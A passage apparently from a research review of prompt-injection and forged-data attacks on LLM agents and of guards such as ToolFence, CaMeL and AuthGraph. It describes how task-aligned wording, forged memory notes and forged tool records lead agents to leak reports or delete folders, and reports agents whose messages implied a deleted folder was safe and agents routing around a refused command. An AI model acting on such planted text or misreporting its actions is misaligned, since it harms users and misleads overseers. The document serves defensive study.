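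Choi and colleagues demonstrated attacks of this kind on commercial products. They told three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, to apply a fix recommended by a project's maintainer, and the agents accepted a stranger's command as the maintainer's. Three browser agents misidentified a button on a shopping page. The same attack failed against OpenAI's Atlas browser, which gives page elements random identifiers that an attacker can't predict. The Hacker News reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic confirmed the attacks were valid. Choi knew of no released or planned fix, and no one had publicly reported a real attack using the method.

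The researchers then added 108 forged-data attacks to AgentDojo and ran them against an agent using GPT-5.2. Without a defence, 49.1 percent succeeded, compared with 0.2 percent of 935 attacks that planted instructions. Training had taught the model to ignore planted instructions but not to notice forged data. The table gives the results for four defences.

| Defence | How it decides | Forged-data attacks that succeeded | Benign utility |
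|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| AlignmentCheck | A language model compares the agent's actions with the user's request | 45.4% | Not given here |
| Random tags | Field names carry a tag that an attacker can't guess | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent | A policy limits the arguments of each tool | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strict setting | Software tracks the source of every value | 0% | 36.5% |

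AlignmentCheck allowed 94 of the 108 attacks. It referred the other 14 to a human, but gave the right reason for only one of them. This is a serious problem for guards that use a language model to compare an action with the request, because the guard reads the same forged record as the agent. If the finance director really had named that reviewer, sending the report would have been correct.

Tracking sources outside the model stopped every attack, but the agent completed fewer than half as many harmless tasks. A less strict setting of CaMeL let 23.1 percent of attacks through, partly because a bug removed the source labels when a model extracted values from a tool result. Progent, which limits arguments and doesn't track sources, let slightly fewer through, so such limits can also stop a good share of these attacks.

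The test used one model and attacks that didn't adapt to each defence. It also counted false final answers as successful attacks, even when there was no side effect, so the percentages cover more than authority confusion. The contrast between forged data and planted instructions is still too large to dismiss.

### When the permission names a source

IntentFlow would probably block the reviewer the stranger named, but it might also block the real one. The user never typed a reviewer's name, so an intent contract made from the request alone has no value to compare with the proposed recipient. The user authorized "the person the director names", and a guard can't apply that permission without knowing who wrote the comment.

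The best reply from those who favour checking origin is that some permissions can't be checked without a record of sources, even if a trusted source doesn't amount to permission. *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas in one rule. The user's request and the company's policy must permit the operation and its target, while the remaining details may come from either trusted or outside sources. In the paper's example, an invoice may set the amount of a payment but may not redirect it to another account.

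*ToolFence* includes an argument's source in the permission. Its records can require an argument to equal a value in the request, or to come from a particular field in a particular tool's output. If a user asks an agent to pay the recipient named in a bill, ToolFence can require the account number to come from that bill. It would then reject an account number from another file, even if the agent had copied it correctly and the file were otherwise trustworthy.

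Such a rule still depends on the source being trustworthy. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) presents AuthGraph, which works out from the request which tools may supply each argument and compares them with the tools that actually did. The paper acknowledges that the check passes if an attacker has corrupted the expected tool's own data. AuthGraph would accept a false address for Alice from a corrupted staff directory, because the directory is the expected source. IntentFlow would block the false address or refer it to the user, unless its alias list contained the same error. But if the list had no entry for Alice, IntentFlow would also block her correct address or refer it to the user.

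ToolFence has a related limit. In one AgentDojo task, the user's request gives the attacker's account number as a new landlord's, so every traced value leads back to the user. The researchers call this an intrinsic limitation of tracing values, and it let five unauthorized proposals through. IntentFlow's rule would also accept the account, since the number is in the request. The user has been deceived before the agent starts work, and neither check has anything to compare the number with.

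### How much each check adds

Figures for the value of origin checks vary widely. ToolFence applied its restrictions one after another to a set of 285 unauthorized proposals. Limiting the tool stopped 31, and requiring the right source stopped another 23. Rules about the stage of the task and the number of uses stopped 113 each. These shares are weak evidence about real attacks, because the researchers deliberately added proposals that broke the stage and repetition rules.

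In another ToolFence test, with Llama 3.3 70B and attacks planted in tool results and stored memory, removing all restrictions on argument values raised attack success from 5.1 to 24.0 percent. The restrictions covered both values copied from the request and values from a required source, so the test shows that checking arguments matters but not how much of the benefit comes from checking their origin.

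PROVISO's results don't separate the two either. PROVISO is a trained network that compares a proposed action with an alternative before either takes effect. On AgentDojo, it reduced attack success to 0.28 percent while the agent completed 85.4 percent of its tasks under attack. But PROVISO doesn't give outside text its own label on that benchmark, and none of the ablations in the main text removes the source labels. Yan and colleagues also trained it separately for each benchmark and didn't test it against attackers who adapt to it.

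A simulated payment task provides somewhat better evidence that comparing sources helps. The user authorizes an invoice, and the outside records differ from it in a quarter of cases. PROVISO normally reads the stored text twice. When the researchers suppressed the second reading, utility fell from 88.5 to 78.5 percent, and the drop was 13 points larger when the sources differed. Unsafe transfers stayed below 0.4 percent with or without the second reading, so it helped the agent complete the task more than it improved security.

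A guard can also use a value's origin to decide when to look more closely, without basing the outcome on it. SARA, the guard from *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, uses origin this way, so it doesn't treat every looked-up account number as suspicious.

An experiment could measure how much each check contributes by running the same agent on the same tasks with no guard, an origin check, an authorization check, and both checks together. The tasks should include authorized and unauthorized values from trusted sources, outside sources and forged records. Some requests should name a value directly, and others should leave the choice to a particular source. The guards should extract permissions and label sources themselves, because supplying perfect contracts favours the authorization check and supplying perfect labels favours the origin check. Attackers should know which guard they face and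 be able to revise their text.

The main results would be the attacks that only one check stops and the authorized actions that only one check blocks. Task completion alone isn't a good enough measure of blocked authorized actions, because in 13 of the 420 live runs in *Influence Is Not Authority*, the benchmark recorded a completed task even though the effect the user had authorized was lost.

The experiment would also need more attacks than most of these studies used. Suppose an authorization check alone lets 5 percent of attacks through and adding an origin check reduces this to 2 percent. If each guard were tested on a separate set of attacks, researchers would need nearly 600 independent attacks per guard to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Running the same attacks against every guard could reduce that number, but reworded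 versions of one attack would not count as independent attacks.

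## Can a plausible suggestion be told from a necessary step?

Most tasks involve steps that the user never mentions. An agent that installs a software package may have to change a system setting, and some companies require an audit copy of every quarterly report. An attacker can therefore present an unauthorized step as setup, audit or compliance work. The agent's model, a guard or a human approver might still recognize the step as unauthorized.

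A necessary step isn't always an authorized one, as the contract renewal in OpenAI's invoice example showed. But people who ask for a result usually accept the ordinary steps that lead to it, so an attacker gains a lot by making a step look necessary.

### Crude and task-aligned wording

David Mellafe Zuvic tested how agents respond to the same forbidden request worded in two ways. The crude form simply asked for the action, while the task-aligned form presented it as necessary to finish the user's task. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* summarizes the results, and a companion manuscript, *Task-aligned prompt injection*, describes the benchmark in full. The table shows how often three models attempted the action.

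| Model | Crude wording | Task-aligned wording | Paired trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 28.3% | 100% | 46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 57.1% | 70 |
| Mistral Large | 2.7% | 45.9% | 74 |

The better wording didn't always help the attacker. With Latam-GPT, a version of Llama 3.1 70B, the rate fell from 24 to 4 percent in Spanish. It rose from 32 to 52 percent in English, though that could be chance. Mellafe Zuvic ran the model compressed and without its usual way of calling tools, so he draws no general conclusion about Spanish.

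A separate sweep tested 27 models with the task-aligned wording. The 12 cheaper models, the kind companies choose for high-volume work, attempted the forbidden action 60.3 percent of the time on average. The 15 flagship models averaged 18.9 percent, though some of them also had high rates. GPT-4o-mini and GLM-4.5-Air attempted it every time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never did. The summary gives no confidence interval for the difference between the groups.

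All these figures count attempts, not breaches, because the test environment kept real data from leaving. The surrounding software can also stop an attempt from having its intended effect.

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) reports tests of attacks planted in tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. With one framework, AG2, it counts 37 attacks as successful. In 24 of these, the agent read a planted secret file. In the other 13, it issued a call containing the attacker's address, but the test server standing in for the attacker never received a request.

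The paired comparison of crude and task-aligned wording uses a narrow set of scenarios. Mellafe Zuvic wrote all of them, each lasts a single turn, and the planted text always arrives the same way. In the 27-model sweep, a score of zero is weak evidence of how a model will do on other tests. In a separate experiment in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, a model listed as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview followed a forged note and tried to delete files in 95 of 150 trials.

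Other studies also find that wording matters. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested ten kinds of planted request to leak data on GPT-4o, an older model, and none succeeded. Variants of one request, reworded as part of the task's specification, succeeded 40 percent of the time on average, and two of them succeeded every time. One of those two never worked on GPT-4o-mini, though other wordings did, so a filter built from one model's failures may not protect another. In *VATS*, Patel and Pai (2026) found that four models followed instructions in a tool's error message more often than instructions in an ordinary result (50 against 16.7 percent on average). However, the comparison used very few ordinary messages, and two production coding tools resisted the attack.

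*INFUSE* (2026) suggests why a user may not notice that an agent has followed planted instructions. GPT-5 often treated these instructions as prerequisites of the task and carried them out alongside the requested work, which it completed in 94.3 percent of attacked runs. Across the models in the benchmark, a judge model counted 19.6 percent of attacked runs as compromised, and no model explicitly refused more than 1 percent of the time.

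### Requests that claim no authority

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, by independent researcher Jun Wen Leong, studies agents that keep notes in memory between sessions. In the main experiment, one note told the agent to preserve a project folder, while a forged note claimed official authority for a cleanup. Leong tried 50 wordings of the forged note on 29 models, which gave 14,294 valid trials with simulated deletions. In the corrected version, dated 20 October 2026, Leong scores these trials in three ways.

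| What counts as acting on the forged note | Average across the 29 models |
|---|---|
| A delete call that names the protected folder | 1.21% |
| A delete call that covers the protected folder, including one on a folder that contains it | 12.9% |
| Any delete call | 20.2% |

Leong fixed the first rule before collecting the data and chose the second afterwards. This makes the first rule less likely to have been chosen because it gave a convenient result, but it counts an agent that deletes the whole workspace as having left the project folder alone. The second rule comes closer to measuring the harm a user would care about. Without the forged note, the rate was below 1 percent under every rule, so the note clearly made a difference. The size of that difference depends on the choice of scoring rule, which a single headline figure would not show.

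In a later experiment, Leong replaced the forged note with a casual request from a colleague, who gave a reason for the deletion but mentioned no role, rule or priority. All ten models tested carried out the deletion, each in 71 to 150 of its 150 trials. Six of them obeyed the casual request more often than the forged official note. In another test, GPT-5.5 never followed a note with conspicuous markers of authority but followed a calm request with no claim of authority 84 percent of the time.

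These results raise a doubt about the term "authority confusion". Qin and colleagues' definition covers an agent that acts on a casual note, because it requires only that the agent treated the content as sufficient reason to act. The term is narrower, and suggests that the model mistook the writer for someone entitled to give orders. A model may instead carry out any reasonable request it finds, without representing the writer's authority at all. Ye and colleagues' role probes could help tell these explanations apart, since the model might internally represent a casual note as the user's own words.

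It is also debatable whether the casual request led to a violation. The system prompt told the agent to consult its memory and did not forbid deletion, and this experiment included no note with instructions to preserve anything. A developer who sets up an agent this way has arguably given the memory some authority. Leong therefore interprets the result as a willingness to act on unverified notes rather than a failure to resolve a conflict.

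Claims of authority do matter when a rule forbids the action. In a control experiment, the system prompt barred the agent from deleting files, but the user asked for a deletion. A note that claimed to have raised the agent's permissions led to a delete call in 53 of 150 trials. A note of the same length that gave a practical reason led to none. "Confusion about authority" describes those 53 calls well, but 50 of them came from GPT-4.1-mini, three from GPT-5.1 and none from GPT-5.5. For agents that obey a casual note, "acting without authorization" is more accurate because it doesn't imply that anyone's authority misled them.

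### Asking the model to check

A developer could tell the model to look for forged authority before it acts, which often worked in Leong's tests. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4 and several other models flagged the forged note as fabricated or unverifiable in all 150 trials and deleted nothing. Results for weaker models depended heavily on the exact instruction. With one version, GPT-4.1-mini flagged the note as doubtful in 141 trials and deleted files in six. With a longer version that ended by telling the model to proceed with the user's request, it never flagged the note and deleted files every time.

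Models voiced doubt in the same response as the deletion in only 25 of the 509 deletions that followed an instruction to check. Most failures therefore came from models that found the note acceptable, so better reasoning about whether to act on a suspicion would have prevented few of them.

A model that flags forged notes may also flag harmless ones. When Leong gave the models a neutral maintenance note with the same instruction to check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged it in all 150 trials and Claude Sonnet 5 in 101. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and o3 did better, always flagging the forged note and never the neutral one. But the neutral note contained no request, so a model could get this result by distrusting every note that contains one, including a genuine note from the company's administrator.

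Leong used other models to judge which responses expressed doubt, and no human has audited those judgements or replicated the study. The models also ran behind a gateway that may have changed between sessions. The exact rates could easily differ elsewhere. But the wording of an instruction changed GPT-4.1-mini's results too much for these problems to explain, since Leong tested both wordings in the same campaign.

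### Guards against an attacker who adapts

A guard that reads the same note as the agent has the same difficulty. If an attacker copies a genuine company notice word for word and changes only the address, the guard can't detect the forgery from the wording alone. It needs other information, such as the company's actual audit address. Wording can still give away careless attackers, and most published tests use fixed attacks that a guard's designers could anticipate.

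In October 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues tested published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting their attacks to each defence. The attacks usually succeeded against most of the defences, although the original papers had generally reported very few successful attacks. A low success rate for fixed attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence works, though the result doesn't show that every defence fails.

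There is less evidence about newer guards. AttriGuard withstood most adaptive attacks in its designers' own test, but the published tests of AIRGuard and SARA included no adaptive attacks. AIRGuard missed some fixed attacks because it did not classify the decisive action as risky.

In November 2026, *The Devil is in the Context* tested several defences on newly generated attacks. These attacks weren't adapted to each defence, but they differed from the benchmark cases selected for the paper. No attack succeeded on those benchmark cases, with or without a defence.

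| Defence | Attack success on the new cases | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | Not given here |
| CaMeL | 2.5% | 27.5% |
| PromptArmor, a filter for planted instructions | 7.5% | 90% |
| DeBERTa, a trained detector | 7.5% | 40% |
| SecAlign 70B, a model trained to resist injection | 17.5% | Not given here |
| MELON | 20% | Not given here |

The percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases, so the difference between MELON and no defence may be a single attack. The old cases would have made all these defences look equally good. PromptArmor and DeBERTa stopped the same share of the new attacks but reduced the agent's usefulness by very different amounts.

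An agent can have a low attack success rate and still fail by discarding instructions it needs. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *SecFid* that a model can avoid carrying out a planted instruction either by treating it as information or by dropping it. A benchmark that records only whether the model acted counts both as secure. But an agent that drops every sentence containing a command will also drop the steps in a genuine setup guide.

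Leong's monitor requires every note to carry a cryptographic signature, so it does not need to judge the wording. It rejected all 750 forged, altered, reused, expired or unsigned notes before the model received them. This shows that the program works as designed, but not how it would fare against someone looking for flaws. The token gate from the same study then checks each deletion.

The harder case is a validly signed note from a legitimate tool that has passed on an attacker's request. In 42 trials, the agent also held a valid token for the folder named in the note. The deletion went ahead in 31 of them, although the owner hadn't asked for it. In 150 trials where the owner had approved a deletion, the agent carried out at least one deletion in 120. The monitor treated the two kinds of deletion alike because the signature, token and folder were valid in both, and it could have told them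 apart only by knowing what the owner wanted.

### What people approve

Many products leave that judgement to the user. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97 percent of permission prompts.

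That figure doesn't prove that users are careless. If 97 percent of the proposed commands were harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97 percent of them. Anthropic notes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. To measure attention, a study would need to include commands that users should reject.

In such a test reported by the software company Hyrax, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 percent), while the classifier that decides whether commands may run without a prompt in auto mode blocked 937 (89 percent). Testers stopped about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

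The comparison favours a product that Anthropic sells, and the figures come second-hand. The comparison is also incomplete without a false-alarm rate, since a classifier that blocked everything would catch all 1,053 commands. Even so, a catch rate of 13.6 percent would be hard to defend as the last protection before a payment or a deletion. The decline over a session fits the argument in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than growing trust.

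A classifier can make serious mistakes too. Willison (2026) describes a demonstration in which auto mode allowed a malicious program to start and then blocked Claude's command to stop it. The security researcher who ran the demonstration recommends running unattended agents in a container or another sandbox with restricted network access. Willison later agreed with a reader that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed malicious instructions from the website.

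### When the approved action isn't the one that runs

An attentive user can still approve the wrong thing if the prompt leaves out information they need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't tell them enough to decide. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but a user who approves it permits whatever code the script contains without learning what that code does.

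Products can also run something other than what the user approved. Santos-Grueiro's collection of security advisories includes commands with arguments that the approval window never displayed. The approval itself can also be forged. According to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), the firm Manifold Security found that Anthropic's Claude for Chrome starts certain built-in tasks after a click without checking that the user made it. Another browser extension can fake the click and have the assistant read the user's email, documents and calendar. The attacker first needs an extension in the user's browser, but the user can't prevent the attack by reading prompts carefully.

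Refusing a command may not prevent its effect. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another route after a refusal. This is useful if the user objected only to opening a particular file, but if the user objected to the action's purpose, the agent may reach the same result with a different command.

### What a prompt would have to show

For the Q3 request, a useful prompt might read: "Send the Q3 report to Alice and to one address outside the company? The outside address comes from a project note, not from your request. Alice will receive the report even if you leave that address out."

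The first sentence gives the effect and the recipients, as OpenAI recommends. The second shows that somebody else suggested the extra recipient. The third separates the suggestion from the task, so the user can refuse the copy without giving up the email to Alice. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends making it visible whether an action can be undone, so a prompt for a deletion should also state this.

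Software outside the agent's model should supply these facts. In Leong's main experiment, the agent issued a delete call on a folder containing the protected one in 1,659 trials, and two judge models read its messages in nearly all of them. In 62 percent, the messages both reported a deletion and stated or implied that the protected folder was safe. A user who relied on the agent's description would have approved losing the folder. Forged data of the kind Choi and colleagues studied could also corrupt the second sentence of the Q3 prompt if a model had to work out where the address came from.

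The third sentence is the hardest to produce. Software can easily check that Alice would still get an email if another recipient were removed. Checking whether a package will work without a particular setting is harder, although software could test the installation both ways in a sandbox. That test would still miss some compulsory steps, such as keeping a legally required record, because the task would run without them.

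Approval prompts also have to be rare enough that people read them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research showing that users may not understand a request they are shown, and that they pay less attention to repeated warnings. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) examines one way to reduce the number of prompts. Users write standing rules in plain language about the consequences they will accept, and the system asks them only about actions the rules don't settle. Once a user approves an action, the software must run exactly that action and ask again if its effect changes.

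### A test with matched steps

Most of these experiments compare an attack with no attack, or a planted request with a note that asks for nothing. Neither comparison shows whether anyone can tell a planted step from a genuine one. A better test would use pairs of tasks that contain the same step in the same words, where company policy or the software requires the step in one task and an attacker has added it in the other. Models, guards and people would all judge the same pairs, and the researchers would count both the planted steps that ran and the genuine ones that didn't.

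Each participant should judge the pairs first from the text alone, then with a way to check, such as the company's audit policy or a sandbox. When the wording is identical, nobody should beat chance from the text alone. The second condition would show whether participants check and whether checking gives them the right answer. A further set of pairs, in which attackers write their own wording and revise it after each failure, would show how much the wording of real attacks helps participants recognize them.

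*On Task, Off Track* already uses part of this design. It plants requests close to the user's task, compares them with more distant ones at the same position and with the same number of attempts, and excludes violations that also occur without the planted text. The same method could be used with human reviewers, who should see the pairs late in a long session of ordinary prompts as well as at the start. If people and guards improved greatly once they could check a policy, developers would have good reason to require that check before every consequential action. If they improved little, a plausible explanation would remain dangerous even when they had the facts to refute it.

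## Can the limits of a task be read from the user's request?

To compare an action with the user's task, a guard needs a description of what the task permits, and often the only source is a sentence the user typed. "Find the Q3 report and email it to Alice" doesn't give Alice's address or mention searching for the file. "Send it to my manager" gives a role instead of a name. "Pay the bill in this file" leaves the payee and the amount to the file, and "do what the checklist says" leaves even the choice of action to the checklist.

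*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the tasks in AgentDojo by how much each request leaves for outside content to determine. A fully specified request gives the action and all its details. A parameter-open request gives the action but leaves the agent to look up a detail, such as the payee. An action-open request, such as one to do everything on an online to-do list, leaves the agent to find out what to do.

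With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded in 87.5 percent of action-open cases, compared with 63.9 and 43.3 percent in the other two categories. PIGuard, a detector that screens text for planted instructions, stopped this attack completely. A language model then revised the planted text over six rounds, given only each version's success rate. Against PIGuard, the revised attacks succeeded in 54.2 percent of action-open cases and 17.3 percent of fully specified ones. The action-open percentages are all multiples of one twenty-fourth, which suggests about 24 cases. If those cases are independent, the revised attacks' true success rate on action-open requests could be anywhere from 35 to 72 percent. Even the low end is about twice the 17.3 percent measured for fully specified requests.

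Ma and colleagues explain that when a user hands over the choice of action, planted text doesn't have to look like an instruction, because it can pass for another item on a list. A filter then has little to detect, so a guard needs another way to identify which items the user wanted.

### How ToolFence writes its permissions

ToolFence, the guard that ties an argument's source to the permission, divides this work between language models and ordinary software. Before the agent reads anything from outside, an isolated model called the compiler receives the user's request and a list of tools that the operator has reviewed. It never receives tool descriptions written by third parties. The compiler writes a set of permissions, each in the form

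γ = (tool, op, ef, r, E, κ, {pᵢ ↦ βᵢ})

Here op is the operation and ef is its effect, such as reading, communicating or paying. r specifies whether the agent may reuse the permission, E lists the evidence a call depends on, and κ is the number of permitted uses. Each argument pᵢ has a rule βᵢ, which can fix the argument's value or its source. The rule can also leave the choice to the agent, but only if the argument doesn't decide whom or what the call reaches.

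Software corrects some mistakes the compiler might make. It replaces the operation, effect and reuse entries with those on the operator's list, so the compiler can't label a payment as a read. The compiler must also quote the words in the request that support each permission for an action with a side effect, and the software checks that the request contains them. According to the prompt published in *ToolFence*, mentioning a hotel does not authorize a reservation, and a request to book a flight does not extend to a rental car.

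When the agent proposes a call, a monitor that uses no language model applies four tests:

StageOK ∧ ToolEffectOK ∧ BindOK ∧ (κ_free > 0)

The monitor allows a call only if the task has reached the right stage, the tool and effect match a permission, every argument satisfies its rule, and at least one use remains. It reserves that use before the call runs, then marks it as used if the call succeeds, restores it if the call verifiably did not run, and keeps it reserved if the outcome is unknown. Tool results go into a separate evidence store, where they can supply a value that a permission requires but can't create a permission.

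If no permission covers a call, a second isolated model, the judge, decides whether the user's request needs a call of that kind. The published prompt gives the judge the request, the tool, its effect and the required source of each argument, but not the proposed values. The judge must refuse if the agent made up a sensitive value, such as a payee. If the judge approves, the agent has to propose the call again, and the monitor checks it like any other.

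*ToolFence* illustrates the design with three cases.

| Request | What the agent meets during the task | What ToolFence does |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a stated amount to the recipient named in a bill file | A message from another source gives a different account | The monitor blocks the payment, because the account number didn't come from the bill |
| Reply to an email with a named file from a cloud drive | The compiler forgot to permit a search of the drive | The judge can add the permission, and the agent proposes the search again |
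| Log in to a website | The site emails a one-time code with an instruction to enter it on a confirmation page | The agent can follow the instruction, provided that the permissions for the login cover reading the code and entering it |

In the cloud-drive case, the permissions have to expand after work begins, which gives an attacker a chance to influence them. In the login case, the agent follows an outside instruction without expanding its task. An attacker could plant a message to get the agent to enter the same code on another website, so a safe permission would also have to specify the website where the code may be entered.

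### How well it worked

ToolFence's developers, at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, ran all the tests, including those of rival defences. On AgentDojo with Alibaba's model Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced attack success from 21.2 percent to zero. The share of harmless tasks the agent completed fell from 66.3 to 64.3 percent, or by about two of 97 tasks. CaMeL also stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 43.1 percent of harmless tasks. AIRGuard's designers had measured losses of 11 to 18 points for their own guard, though on a different benchmark.

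In 200 AgentDojo runs, a task took 6.31 seconds on average without a defence, 10.3 seconds with ToolFence (1.63 times as long) and 81.7 seconds with CaMeL (12.95 times as long). ToolFence is faster than CaMeL because its monitor handles most calls without a language model.

The AgentDojo attacks used six fixed styles of wording, and none was tailored to ToolFence. Only 85 of the 609 attack pairs keep the user's tool and change an argument, as in the changed-payee case. Zero successes in 85 independent attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3.5 percent.

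ToolFence did much worse on AgentLAB, a benchmark of long attacks that spread planted text over several records. With Qwen3-max, attacks succeeded 76.3 percent of the time without a defence and 29.4 percent of the time with ToolFence. The developers explain that the scattered text can make a malicious step look necessary to the task, so the judge may approve too broad a permission. The attackers prepared these texts against a different model and didn't revise them for ToolFence, so an attacker who studied the judge might succeed more often.

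Yet in an experiment with Llama 3.3 70B on Agent Security Bench, another set of attacks, removing the judge from the full system cut the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 44.3 to 35.8 percent. With no defence, it completed 40.1 percent. The compiler must therefore have left out many steps that the tasks required. Removing the judge lowered attack success only slightly, from 5.1 to 4.8 percent. The judge's additions were thus mostly harmless on this benchmark, though its developers blame them for some of the successful attacks on another.

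### Rules, expected calls and confirmed limits

Progent, an earlier guard, also limits what each tool may do. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* describes it as a language for rules that allow or forbid a tool call, for example by comparing an argument with a limit or a pattern. Progent can revise its rules during the task. It held up fairly well when Ma and colleagues let their attacker adapt to it, with 7.7 percent of attacks succeeding on GPT-4o-mini, and it lowered benign utility on AgentDojo by at most seven points.

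AuthGraph compares the agent's tool calls with an expected sequence and checks which tool supplied each argument. A planner that receives only the user's request and the list of tools writes the sequence and the rules for where each argument must come from. Suppose a user asks an agent to book travel to a conference, and a hotel listing contains a planted flight code. Booking a flight is an expected call, but the code has to come from the flight search, so AuthGraph blocks the booking.

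AuthGraph allows some unexpected calls, because the planner may have left out a useful step, such as checking the calendar before booking. A language model decides whether each unexpected call is a harmless addition or looks like the work of an attacker. In the developers' AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, attacks succeeded 40 percent of the time without a defence, 1 percent with AuthGraph, and 21 percent with AuthGraph when this step was removed. Much of the protection therefore comes from a judgement made during the task rather than from the sequence written beforehand.

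*ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that derives rules from the user's stated goal. The rules cover the tools, file paths and network addresses that the agent may use, and the user confirms them before the first tool runs. The guard blocks any call that matches a forbidden pattern, even if the call also matches a permitted one. It refers calls that match neither to the user.

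Confirming the rules once takes less of the user's attention than confirming every call. But the user must do so before the agent finds the file or the address, so she can approve only a description of them. If the Q3 rules permit email to anyone in the staff directory, they also permit a leak to the wrong colleague. Zhao and colleagues report ClawGuard's largest gain on SkillInject, which plants instructions in skill files. Averaged over five models, the share of attacks stopped rose from 56.67 to 86.67 percent. ClawGuard also has a language model inspect each skill before its first use, so the gain doesn't show how well the task rules work alone.

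### Tasks that require a stranger's instructions

Defences that fix a task's limits early can look better than they are on benchmarks with predictable tasks. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way, and that outside text in such benchmarks rarely contains a helpful instruction. A defence can then score well by holding the agent to its first plan and ignoring every instruction in outside text.

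Their own benchmark has 60 tasks and 560 attacks (fewer than SARA's developers report using) in shopping, software projects and daily life. Every task requires replanning and includes at least one legitimate third-party instruction that the agent needs, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's. Planted text appears only where an outsider could plausibly put it, such as in an advertising banner.

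The table gives results for agents running GPT-4o.

| Defence | Attack success | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 53.3% |
| Repeating the user's request | 31.2% | 63.3% |
| PIGuard, a detector | 1.7% | 10.0% |
| Tool Filter, which picks the tools at the start | 4.2% | 8.3% |
| Progent | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| DRIFT, which plans first and reviews departures from the plan | 0.8% | 30.0% |

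CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks, because its program can't include steps that become known only later. Tool Filter removed tools that seemed unnecessary at the start. Progent could in principle adapt, but Li and colleagues found that it often assigned the wrong access when there were many tools, and that these errors built up until it blocked almost everything useful. PIGuard couldn't tell helpful instructions from malicious ones.

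One task is worth 1.7 points of utility, so differences of a few points mean little, but the fall from 53.3 percent to below 10 percent is far larger. The attacks all used one standard wording, and the researchers describe them as relatively weak against the newest models. The low attack rates are therefore poor evidence of security, even for the defences that left some tasks working.

AuthGraph later did better on the same benchmark in its developers' own tests. With GPT-4o, it reduced attack success from 39 to 2 percent, while benign utility fell only from 53 to 51 percent. With GPT-4o-mini, utility fell further, from 50 to 37 percent. To handle unexpected results, AuthGraph marks some steps in advance as replanning points and lists the tools that the planner may add there. When the agent reaches such a point, the planner reads what the agent has found and writes the next steps, and software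 rejects any tool that isn't on the list.

AgentDyn can't show whether the other defences would work if agents could ask the user. The agents often stopped to request confirmation, so the researchers told them to finish every task without it. The ToolFence paper describes AgentDyn but doesn't test ToolFence on it. This omission is significant because ToolFence was designed partly for cases where an agent should follow a website's legitimate instruction.

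### When the user tells the agent to obey a document

Suppose the user tells the office agent to "do what the quarter-end checklist says". The finance team wrote the checklist, which includes emailing the Q3 report to Alice and deleting old drafts. Someone else has added an instruction to send a copy to an outside address. SARA excludes full delegation of this kind, but anyone who runs an agent on checklists still needs a way to handle it.

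One answer is that a user who tells an agent to perform the actions in an email has authorized all of them. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* takes roughly this position, arguing that the user has chosen to trust the email, so any harm from tampering follows from her choice and is not an authorization violation. This view fits how people work, since the finance team may know better than the user which steps the company requires, and an agent that questioned each step would be a poor assistant.

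But the user trusted the finance team, and she may not have known that others could edit the file. A manager who tells a new employee to follow a checklist would not normally say she had approved a step that a stranger wrote in. Holding the user responsible also doesn't stop the report from leaving the company. AuthGraph itself limits the delegation, since the document can trigger calls only to tools on the planner's list.

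That limit reflects a second position, that the user authorized what the document instructs, but only within bounds. She could expect a quarter-end checklist to involve finance files and emails to colleagues, but not to add a new payee. These bounds are hard to draw. A list of permitted tools would still allow the copy sent outside the company, and AuthGraph acknowledges that attackers may act within the permitted tools. Limiting recipients to the company would block that copy, but it would also block a genuine instruction to send the report to the auditors. The right bounds can't be determined from the user's sentence, so they have to come from company policy or from knowledge of what such checklists normally contain.

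The third position requires asking the user again. The agent would read the checklist without acting on it, and software would show the user the emails and deletions it calls for, with their actual targets. Her consent would then cover the real recipients rather than a document she hasn't seen. Ameur and colleagues' results give this some support, since their guard completed twice as many harmless requests when it referred unresolved endpoints to a user who always answered correctly. But real users pay less attention as prompts accumulate, and an agent that works overnight may have nobody to ask. Ma and colleagues also cite research in which agents became much more vulnerable to planted text once they sought clarification, which is a reason to have software outside the agent's model ask the question.

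The best policy is probably to require further permission for only some items. The agent can read the checklist, prepare drafts and carry out items within bounds set by the company without asking again. The software can group new recipients, payments and deletions into one request for approval. If nobody answers, the agent should leave those items undone and report them. This would delay some legitimate work, but a delay is easier to fix than a leaked report.

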